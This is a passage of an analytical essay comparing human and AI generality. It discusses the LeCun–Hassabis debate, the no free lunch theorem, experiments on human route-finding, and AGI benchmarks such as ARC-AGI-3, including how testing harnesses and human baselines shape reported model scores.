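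The AlphaFold example is convincing for protein folding, where a small improvement can be worth a lot. The argument about energy is weaker, because a system doesn't have to divide its energy equally among tasks. It could spend half on the most important task, a quarter on the next, and so on, and do the important ones well. The paper also accepts that a system could contain several specialised parts and send each task to the right one. Such a system might fold proteins and also fold laundry. The argument therefore supports building specialised parts, but it doesn't show that the whole system should be narrow.

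### Hassabis's reply

In December 2025 LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal system could handle every problem, while a general one only has to handle a very wide range.

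If Anyone Builds It makes the same distinction and adds that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue could play only chess. Later methods based on AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, were more general because they also learned to play chess and Atari games, but they couldn't go to the shop for milk. People are far more general than either, even though they can't do everything.

This is a good answer to the examples of Carlsen and the bats, which show only that people are not universal. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they have not confused universality with generality, and that people have neither.

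Hassabis's second argument is that the human brain is an approximate Turing machine, and that in theory such a system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following fixed rules. Turing said that one such machine could do the work of all the others.

A person's adaptability would come from being able to find the right program, not from being able to follow any program. A person with enough paper and patience can follow any program step by step, which makes them an approximate Turing machine. A cheap laptop is one in the same sense, yet it can't learn chess unless someone gives it a program that can learn it.

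A single learner also can't learn everything computable. Imagine a computer program that reads a series of 0s and 1s and predicts each digit before seeing it. Someone with a copy of the program could run it to get each prediction, then write down the opposite digit. A computer could produce this series too, but the program would get every digit wrong, however much time and memory it had. If the brain is an approximate Turing machine, there should also be series it can't learn to predict. Hassabis's argument supports the weaker claim that for any computable task, there is some program a person could follow.

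His third argument is that people invented chess, modern science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is better evidence of human breadth because it concerns what people have done. The 747 is a better example than chess, since people designed chess for other people to play and it would be odd if it didn't suit their minds. To build a 747, engineers had to learn enough about how air behaves around a wing, which nobody designed to be easy for humans to understand.

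### Limited time, memory and attention

According to Webull, LeCun replied that the disagreement is largely about words. He accepted that the brain can in theory perform any computation but said that it is very inefficient at most of them. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise argue that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems because their memory, time and attention are limited.

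LeCun has tried to show how tiny it is by counting. In AI Podcast Clips he points out that about a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose that each fibre is either on or off at any moment. There are then 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. A rule for recognising something, such as a cat, has to answer yes or no to each pattern, so the number of possible rules is

2^(2^1,000,000).

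(LeCun gives the number as 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of patterns. The correct number makes his point much stronger.)

Suppose, generously, that a brain could store 10^15 bits. It could be in at most 2^(10^15) states, so it could learn at most that many rules. Since 2^1,000,000 is about 10^301,030, it could learn almost none of the possible rules.

LeCun is right about the fraction, but the same calculation applies to every computer anyone could build. A computer with a million times as much storage could still learn only a tiny fraction of the rules. If this made people narrow, everything would be narrow, and we would need another word for the difference between the woman and Deep Blue. The calculation also counts every rule equally, including the vast majority, whose yes and no answers follow no pattern and which nobody has any reason to learn.

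LeCun makes a better argument using the same nerve fibres. He says that a person whose fibres were surgically scrambled at random, even in infancy, would never learn to see as well as other people. The visual system relies on signals that arrive next to each other coming from neighbouring points in the world, and scrambling would break this pattern. This is a thought experiment, but it fits what we know about the brain's visual areas, and the reliance it describes is a genuine example of specialisation.

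The assumption that nearby pixels belong together is also useful. A neural network that connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer learns equally well from scrambled and normal pictures, but it usually needs more examples of normal pictures than a network with this assumption built in. People don't see scrambled pictures outside a laboratory, so they lose very little by making the assumption.

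### The no free lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search in 1997. According to the theorem, all methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over every possible problem.

We can check this for a small problem. A lamp has two switches, and a learner has to work out which settings light the lamp. There are four ways to set the switches, and the lamp could be lit or dark for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible wirings, one for each yes-or-no function of two bits.

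Suppose the learner tries three of the four settings and sees the lamp light up whenever exactly one switch is on. Only two of the 16 wirings fit.

| Setting | Wiring A | Wiring B |
|---|---|---|
| Both switches off | Dark | Dark |
| Only the left switch on | Lit | Lit |
| Only the right switch on | Lit | Lit |
| Both switches on | **Lit** | **Dark** |

With both switches on, the lamp is lit under wiring A and dark under wiring B, so the learner will be right half the time, whichever outcome it predicts.

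The first three settings have eight possible sets of answers, and each set fits two wirings that disagree about the fourth. Whatever a learner predicts, it is right about one wiring in each pair, or eight of the 16 (50 percent). A skilled electrician, someone tossing a coin and someone who always predicts the opposite of the electrician all get the same average score.

The electrician's knowledge doesn't help because the theorem gives every wiring the same weight. In real houses, wiring B is common because it lets people turn a staircase light on at the bottom and off at the top. If nine out of ten lamps that pass the first three tests have wiring B, the electrician, who predicts that the lamp will be dark, is right 90 percent of the time, and the person who always says the opposite is right 10 percent.

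Chollet makes this reply on a larger scale. He points out that the theorem gives all problems equal weight, whereas the laws of physics make some problems far more common than others in our universe. But he does not claim that human intelligence is universal. He thinks people are born with assumptions about objects, space, numbers and other people's goals, and that these assumptions let us learn so efficiently.

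Later work measured how unusual real problems are. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) defines complexity as Legg and Hutter do, as the length of the shortest program that describes something. It reports that real data sets can be compressed a lot, while almost no data drawn uniformly at random can be compressed significantly.

Random data resist compression because there are 2^n possible series of n yes-or-no answers, but fewer than 2^(n − 10) descriptions more than ten bits shorter. Fewer than one series in a thousand can therefore have such a description. If all series were equally likely, a learner that expects short descriptions would gain nothing on average, but in practice its expectation is often correct.

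The same work found that networks designed for images have a bias towards simplicity that also helps with tables of data that look nothing like images. A learner needs some assumptions, but they can be broader than "this is a chess position".

Someone who agrees with LeCun could reasonably object that researchers collect data about things they already understand, which would explain why the data turn out to be simple. But the movements of molecules in a gas are a blind spot for people only if another learner could find a pattern in them that we can't. If they have no pattern, no learner could predict them from a few examples.

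The theorem therefore rules out a machine that learns better than every other machine on every problem, but it allows one that can learn everything people can, because those tasks are a tiny and unusual selection of all possible problems. We can't infer from it how broad people's abilities are, so we have to test them.

### Some measured limits

Some human limits are obvious. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the usual method requires 100 single-digit multiplications, and very few people could keep track of the results in their heads. Chollet gives this as an example of a task that needs more working memory than people have. The difficulty is the amount to remember, since anyone who can multiply two-digit numbers already knows the method.

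Chollet also says that people are good at puzzles in two dimensions, much worse in three and effectively unable to handle four. This may be too strong. In 2008 the neuroscientists Tyson Aflalo and Michael Graziano reported that people who practised in a four-dimensional virtual maze learned to point back towards where they had started. However, people need little training to do the same in an ordinary corridor.

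The best evidence of specialisation comes from the travelling salesman problem, in which someone has to find the shortest route that visits every point on a map once and returns to the start. With 10 points there are 181,440 routes, and with 20 there are about 61 million billion. People can't check them all, but in early experiments with 10 and 20 points their routes were close to the best ones known.

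In *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"*, Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006) asked people to find the *longest* route instead of the shortest. They reasoned that people using a general spatial ability should be equally good at both tasks. In two experiments, people did significantly worse at finding long routes. They even did worse than the very simple method of always going to the furthest unvisited point. When looking for short routes, by contrast, untrained adults reliably beat simple methods on maps of up to 60 points.

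People may find short routes more easily than long ones because short routes look tidy. The shortest route through a set of points on a flat map never needs to cross itself, so people can get a good result by drawing a neat loop. A long route is a tangle of crossing lines, and it is hard to see whether a different tangle would be longer.

Chronicle and colleagues consider their results consistent with an inborn ability to find short routes. The results also fit a lifetime of practice, since people often want to shorten a walk and almost never want to make it as long as possible. *Perceptual or Analytical Processing?*, by van Rooij, Schactman and colleagues, describes a similar disagreement, in which some researchers credit people's short routes to automatic perception and others to an intelligent approach.

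The experiments also tested what people could do without training, so they are better evidence about breadth than about adaptability. People could learn the simple method for long routes from a single sentence, and anyone who followed it carefully would do as well as the computer. Acuña and Parada (2010), in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, found that people could improve their short routes by trying the same map repeatedly with feedback. People might be able to improve long routes in the same way.

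Other changes to the problem have had mixed effects. *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes* describes maps of 50 cities in two colours, with a penalty for travelling between cities of different colours. People's routes were between 3 and 32 percent worse than the best possible, a much wider range than on ordinary maps. Several people adapted by switching colours as rarely as they could. The best routes were close to perfect, so at least some people can handle this version of the problem.

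People also sometimes perform poorly because a problem is difficult for every known method, rather than because of a specifically human weakness. Yadav, Hsu and colleagues gave people tasks that, according to the theory of computation, differed in how hard it is to find even an approximately correct answer. Although the theory was about computers, it correctly predicted how well people did.

### Chollet's comparison with physical fitness

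Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. If researchers tested people on running, swimming, sit-ups and throwing a basketball, the scores would probably be correlated, and a physical version of the g factor would summarise them. We would be right to call some people fitter than others, but even the fittest could not survive in deep space or on the surface of Venus.

Chollet thinks human bodies are both general and specialised. They evolved for life in places like the East African savanna, but people can also climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball. Still, the environments people can handle are a very small share of all those in the universe. He says the same of human intelligence, which works for many things our ancestors never did, but not for the great majority of conceivable tasks.

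The comparison with physical fitness shows how LeCun and Hassabis can both be partly right. We call an athlete fit even though she would die on Venus, and we can likewise say she has a broad range of skills even though she can't recognise a random pattern of a million bits.

Minds can change more than bodies can. Someone who finds long routes difficult can learn a better method in a minute, but no amount of training would let a person breathe on Venus. If we judged only by what untrained people can do, we would underestimate human adaptability. It also matters whether we count what people can do with tools, since they have landed spacecraft on Venus without going there.

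### Do tools make people more general?

Writing extends what a person can do without doing the work for her. If she multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper, she still does every step, and the paper stores the results. She could use the same pencil to plan a menu or record a chess game. Hassabis's argument about Turing machines relies on something like this, because without paper a person would quickly run out of memory.

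Notation can also help people reason about things they can't picture. In four dimensions, the distance between two points is

√(a² + b² + c² + d²),

where a, b, c and d are the distances along each dimension. If all four are 1, the answer is 2. A student can work this out without being able to imagine a four-dimensional room. The formula doesn't give her the same ability as a creature that could see in four dimensions, but it lets her solve some of the same problems.

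Computers are harder to classify. If the woman copies Stockfish's moves, she will beat Carlsen, but Stockfish is doing nearly all the chess and has replaced her ability to choose a move. If she writes a program to find long routes on a map, she has to understand the problem, choose a method and check that it works, so it is reasonable to say that the computer has extended her ability.

One way to tell the difference is to change the task a little. If the rules of chess changed, the woman could no longer rely on Stockfish and would have to play unaided. If some roads in the map problem were closed, she could probably rewrite her program. The same test would be useful for a machine with access to tools. To compare it fairly with a person, researchers would have to give both the same tools or give neither any.

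Institutions also extend what humanity can do, although they can narrow each person's skills, as with the welder in the submarine yard. Chollet accepts that people become more general when they pool their abilities and have external resources, but he thinks they would still fall far short of universality. This seems right, since even a civilisation has finite time and memory.

Many of LeCun's examples are about unaided individuals, while Hassabis's include science and aircraft, which depended on tools and institutions. One person can have severe limits even if humanity can get around many of them.

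### Disagreements about words and disagreements about facts

LeCun is right that much of his disagreement with Hassabis is about words. Both accept that people can't do everything and that any finite learner has to specialise to some extent. According to The Decoder, Hassabis said this in his reply. They also agreed that the language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that both said so in Davos in January 2026.

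Some of the remaining questions need a decision about definitions, while others need evidence.

| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Does "general" mean able to do everything, or able to do a wide range of things? | A choice of definition |
| Is Carlsen good at chess? | A choice of whom or what to compare him with |
| Would a system with SAI also be AGI? | A choice of definition |
| Are there useful problems that a machine could learn but people couldn't, even with training and tools? | Finding such a problem and testing both |
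| Do specialised systems beat broad ones that cost the same? | Building both and comparing them |

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the choice of words matters, because researchers who think people are general may try to copy them and ignore useful tasks that people can't do. This is a good reason not to make human abilities the limit of what AI should achieve. But researchers can avoid this mistake and still accept that people have broad abilities. Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, reports that many people in AI and neuroscience still consider humans generalists, especially compared with something like a calculator.

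People are general in the ordinary sense of the word. They can learn a very wide range of unrelated tasks, including many that their ancestors never faced, and the evidence for their limits doesn't contradict this. It would be a mistake, though, to say that they can learn *anything*.

Whether specialised systems outperform broad ones is the more important question for engineers, and a definition can't answer it. Researchers could give two teams the same budget and have one build a single system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry, while the other builds a separate system for each task. If the separate systems did much better at both tasks, that would support Goldfeder and colleagues' advice about how to build AI. It would not show that people are narrow, because a person who can fold laundry and learn biochemistry has both abilities, even if two specialists would do better.

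## How do current AI systems compare with people in breadth and in learning new tasks?

A person who can fold laundry and learn biochemistry has both breadth and adaptability, but researchers need different tests for each. Breadth tests sample many abilities to see which ones an AI system already has, while adaptability tests measure how much experience the system needs to learn unfamiliar tasks.

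### Ten abilities with equal weight

The test in *A Definition of AGI* mainly measures breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 10 points to each of ten abilities from the CHC hierarchy, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI. Some tasks require a system to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses, or to repeat a short sequence after a delay. The table gives the scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

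| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

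Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to acquire new information from recent experience and keep it. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can use information in its prompt, but it loses that information when a new conversation starts unless other software has saved it. This problem is closer to the condition of HM, the patient who could barely form new memories after his operation, than to catastrophic forgetting.

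The retrieval score measures whether a model can fluently recall what it has learned without making anything up. GPT-5 scored 4 points, the same as GPT-4, although it did much better at mathematics and reasoning.

GPT-5's total of 57 is a poor guide to what AI could do by late 2026, because OpenAI has since released much stronger models. The list of abilities is still useful for deciding what to check in a newer model.

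### What an average can hide

Suppose two systems are tested on ten abilities. System A scores 90 percent on each, while system B scores 100 percent on nine and zero on storing memories. Both average 90 percent, but only A could learn a colleague's name on Monday and use it on Tuesday. The minimum, or lowest score, shows this difference because it is 90 percent for A and zero for B.

The minimum has its own faults. A deaf adult might score zero for auditory processing, and HM would have scored close to zero for storing memories, so the minimum would absurdly rank both of them roughly level with a program that could do nothing at all. Anyone who wants to know how broad a system is should look at all ten scores. A summary should at least give the minimum alongside the average.

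José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have proposed a different approach, which separates a system's *capability* from its *generality*. They sort tasks by difficulty and record the proportion that the system solves at each level. Capability, written Ψ, is the area under the resulting curve. To calculate generality, they first multiply each proportion by its difficulty and find the area under that curve, M. The *spread* is then

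S = √(2M − Ψ²),

and generality is 1/S. The spread is zero if a system solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. It grows if the system fails at easy tasks but solves hard ones. The table shows three invented systems, with difficulty running from 0 to 10.

| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 5, and none above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
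| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Every task up to difficulty 2, and none above | 2 | 0 | Infinite |

The second system might solve every verbal task and no spatial ones. It is as capable as the first but much less general. The third is general but not very capable, like an assistant that can do any simple errand and nothing harder.

The measure doesn't show why a system fails. A system that failed half of all tasks at random, across every subject, would get the same score as the one that couldn't do spatial tasks. The result also depends on who decides what is difficult, because multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person but trivial for a calculator. In one comparison, which used a single kind of simple learning task, machines came out as more general than people, but generality on one set of problems need not extend to others.

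### Chollet's measure of learning

None of these scores depends on how a system got its skills. Chollet thinks that this leaves out intelligence itself, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he gives this formula:

I = the average, over every task T in the scope, of ω × θ × Σ (P_C × GD / (P + E)), summed over every curriculum C.

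The terms have the following meanings.

- The **scope** is the range of tasks on which we want to judge the system.
- **θ** is the level of skill that counts as success at a task, and **ω** is how much we value reaching it.
- **C** is a curriculum, one possible course of experience that brings the system to that level, and **P_C** is its probability.
- **GD** is generalisation difficulty. It measures how much of the solution goes beyond what the training examples require. If a method that fits the examples also solves the test, GD is zero.
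- **P** stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already had at the start.
- **E** stands for experience, the amount of relevant new information that the system received while learning.

Suppose three people learn Polish to the same level, GD is 0.5 for all of them, and ω and θ are both 1. The first began with little useful knowledge and needed a moderate amount of teaching, so P is 0.1, E is 0.4, and her score is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second began with the same knowledge but needed much more teaching, so E is 0.9 and her score is 0.5. The third already spoke Czech, a related language, which raises P to 0.6. She needed as much teaching as the first but scores only 0.5, because someone with her head start should have needed less.

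A phrasebook would score zero, even if its Polish sentences were perfect. It can't produce any sentence that its author didn't put there, so nothing it does counts towards GD.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them, like K in Legg and Hutter's measure, by the lengths of the shortest possible programs. Anyone using his definition therefore has to design a test that keeps priors and experience low and generalisation difficulty high.

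### From coloured grids to unexplained games

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, does this with puzzles made of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, which limits the value of other knowledge. The few examples limit experience, and the test puzzles are secret, so a system can't memorise the answers.

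ARC-AGI-2 uses harder puzzles of the same type. People with no special training can solve all of them, but the best entry in the 2025 competition solved only 24 percent. On 4 December 2026 the organisers announced that four teams had passed 85 percent, the threshold for the grand prize. According to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the team's system reached 91.25 percent with open-source AI and no internet access.

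ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple turn-based games and doesn't give the player the rules or the goal. A player has to try things, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test measures how many actions a player takes as well as whether it finishes, because the number of actions shows how much experience it needed. That experience corresponds to E in Chollet's formula.

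The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes how the scoring worked when the test came out in March 2026. For each level that a system completes, its score is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, it gets 25 percent. If it needs 100, it gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and a system gets no bonus for using fewer actions than the person.

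A score is therefore not the percentage of games a system has won. A system could score about 63 percent by finishing every level but using 26 percent more actions than the human baseline on each, or by matching the baseline on levels worth 63 percent of the marks and failing the rest.

The best model at the release, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 percent. Good results on one game were a poor guide to results on the next. Researchers at Duke University wrote software to help Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 play a game the researchers already knew. It scored 97.1 percent on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one. The researchers evidently supplied most of the adaptability behind the higher score.

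By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had raised the record to 7.8 percent. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the set-up.

### Two scores for the same model

A language model can't play a game without software, called a harness, that sends it the state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. Astra's notes were unusually compact, listing objects, coordinates and planned moves in a kind of algebraic shorthand that it made up for each game.

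The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. The Standard harness discards the hidden reasoning after each request, so the model has to continue from its notes.

The table shows some of ARC Prize's results. "Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much the model works through before it answers.

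| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* uses this result to show how much the harness matters. It also corrects a comparison that TNW and others had published, between 99.9 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7 percent, which is still eight times Sol's.

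OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress its earlier context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol's score with these settings as 38.3 percent. (That is nearly five times 7.8, not three, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games.)

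Chollet largely accepted the complaint. He told The Decoder's readers, in effect, that a harness is unfair if someone built it for this test or put knowledge of the test into it, but that settings available to every customer are fair if testers report them and their cost. This seems right, because a person playing a game for ten minutes remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, and a model that can't has a handicap that people don't have. The Standard harness is still the better way to compare one company's models with another's.

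Neither set-up exactly matches the human one. The people ARC Prize tested had no scratch pad, while Astra could write notes even with the Standard harness. In a third set-up, Astra could also run code, and it built maze solvers and planners for particular games. ARC Prize rightly attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

### Had the models practised similar games?

ARC-AGI-3 measures the experience a system uses within a game (Chollet's E) but not what it learned beforehand (P). It tries to keep P small by using games that require only basic ideas. But a company could train a model on thousands of similar games. The model would then need few actions in a new game and would score as a fast learner, even though it had started with more knowledge.

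The Decoder raises this possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the test's format became public. Anthropic has not explained the model's improvement. The best evidence comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as two other recent models, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

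Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, although his test can't show what Anthropic used for training. ARC Prize credits the model with better reasoning, and both explanations could be true. We can't assume the same explanation applies to Astra, whose scores were much higher. Researchers could investigate this by testing Astra on new kinds of game that its developers had no reason to expect.

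People also bring experience to new tasks. Most adults have played some video games, and everyone has spent years moving objects around. A comparison that counted the models' training against them but ignored what people learned in childhood would also be unfair. Chollet's formula would adjust for the priors of both, but nobody knows how to measure those priors well enough to apply it.

### Has AI already reached human generality?

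Some researchers thought AI had already reached human-level intelligence even before these results. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued for this view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, published in *Nature* in February 2026.

1. General intelligence means having enough breadth and enough depth of ability. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking or superhuman skill, since no person has all of these.
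2. We judge that other people have general intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. Language models can hold conversations, write programs, solve hard mathematical problems and discuss almost any subject.
4. So, if we judge them as we judge people, they have general intelligence too.

The first premise is reasonable and close to Hassabis's distinction between general and universal intelligence. The second needs more care, because Deep Blue showed that playing chess well is evidence of wider ability in a person but not in a machine. This objection is weaker for a language model. Engineers wrote Deep Blue to play one game, but nobody programs a language model separately for Spanish, chess and recipes, and anyone can test its range.

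Chen and his co-authors accept that language models need far more data than children do, but they don't think this counts against the intelligence of the finished system. It counts a great deal under Chollet's definition of intelligence. This is probably the most important disagreement between Chollet and Chen's group, and more test results won't settle it, because they disagree about what the tests should measure.

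ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says that Astra represents "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that it is AGI, mainly because the games in ARC-AGI-3 have a fixed format, predictable rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. For example, a person learning to run a kitchen has to cope with late deliveries and customers who change their minds, without being told when she has succeeded.

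Sceptics about AI have often changed the test after a machine passed it. ARC Prize can answer the charge of doing this, because it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. But it admits that it wrongly expected AI systems to go on needing more actions than people, even in games they could finish. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

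These games also don't test whether Astra could use what it learned a week later, because finishing a game requires memory only for that game. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories is therefore still a relevant warning, even though Astra is a much stronger model. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that the scores also don't show whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work. OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks.

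Newer models remain uneven. In November 2026, after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted. One commentator's impression of a new product isn't strong evidence, but it fits the prediction that AI would be a "strange intelligence", with strengths and weaknesses different from ours.

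If AGI means breadth across desk tasks, Chen and his co-authors have a good case, because no single person knows as many languages, programming languages and school subjects as a leading language model. If it means learning new skills as people do and keeping them for years, their case is much weaker, because success at short games is not evidence that a system can do this. If it includes physical tasks such as cooking dinner in a stranger's kitchen, none of these tests is relevant.

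### Which human baseline is fair?

ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but this 100 percent score is for a group and doesn't show that any one person solved every game. According to a passage from the test's technical report, quoted in a post on the forum Elektrine, ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed it. A typical person failed any game that only two of the ten completed, though many games had six or more successful players.

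Whether an AI system seems to beat people can also depend on the baseline. Suppose ten people try a level. Four give up, and the others finish in 20, 25, 30, 40, 50 and 60 actions. An AI system finishes in 30.

| Baseline | Human actions | The AI system's score |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best of the ten players | 25 | 69% |
| Median of the players who finished | 35 | 100% |

The launch rules that The Decoder describes use the second-best player as the human baseline, while ARC Prize's comparison of Astra's actions with people's uses the median player. The claim that Astra beats people on 96 percent of levels therefore compares it with a typical successful player rather than a very good one. That is still a stricter standard than the average adult, because the median excludes people who never finished.

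ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. This gave them more reason to finish quickly than to use few actions, and some may have pressed buttons to see what happened instead of stopping to think. The scoring ignores a model's internal computation, so a model can run for any length of time before each move without penalty. Astra's advantage in the number of actions used might shrink if ARC Prize paid people to use as few as possible.

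An average adult is a sensible baseline for abilities that nearly everyone has, such as following a story or learning a simple game. It is much too low for speaking Polish, which most adults can't do. Hendrycks and colleagues choose a well-educated adult instead, but their sample questions include one on the role of Iran's Guardian Council and one on the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule. Many well-educated adults could answer one of these, but probably few could answer both, so this baseline may be higher than it sounds.

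Experts are the right comparison for judging whether a machine could replace a translator or a chemist. But no one person would match all of the best translator, the best chemist and the best chef, so failing to do so can't show that a machine is less general than a person.

The fairest way to judge an AI system's adaptability is to compare it with a person who has time to learn. ARC Prize's participants tried about nine games in each session, or roughly ten minutes per game, while learning Polish to a professional level takes more than a thousand hours. People are good at learning over both lengths of time, but an AI system that can learn a game in minutes won't necessarily be able to master a skill that takes a person years.

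Researchers could test learning over several months by teaching a newly invented language to a group of adults and an AI system. Both would get the same lessons and the same chances to ask questions and get corrections. Researchers would then test both on new conversations, and test them again after a month without lessons. They would also check whether either had become worse at something it could do before. Since a language model can already use many languages, the adults should include some who can too.
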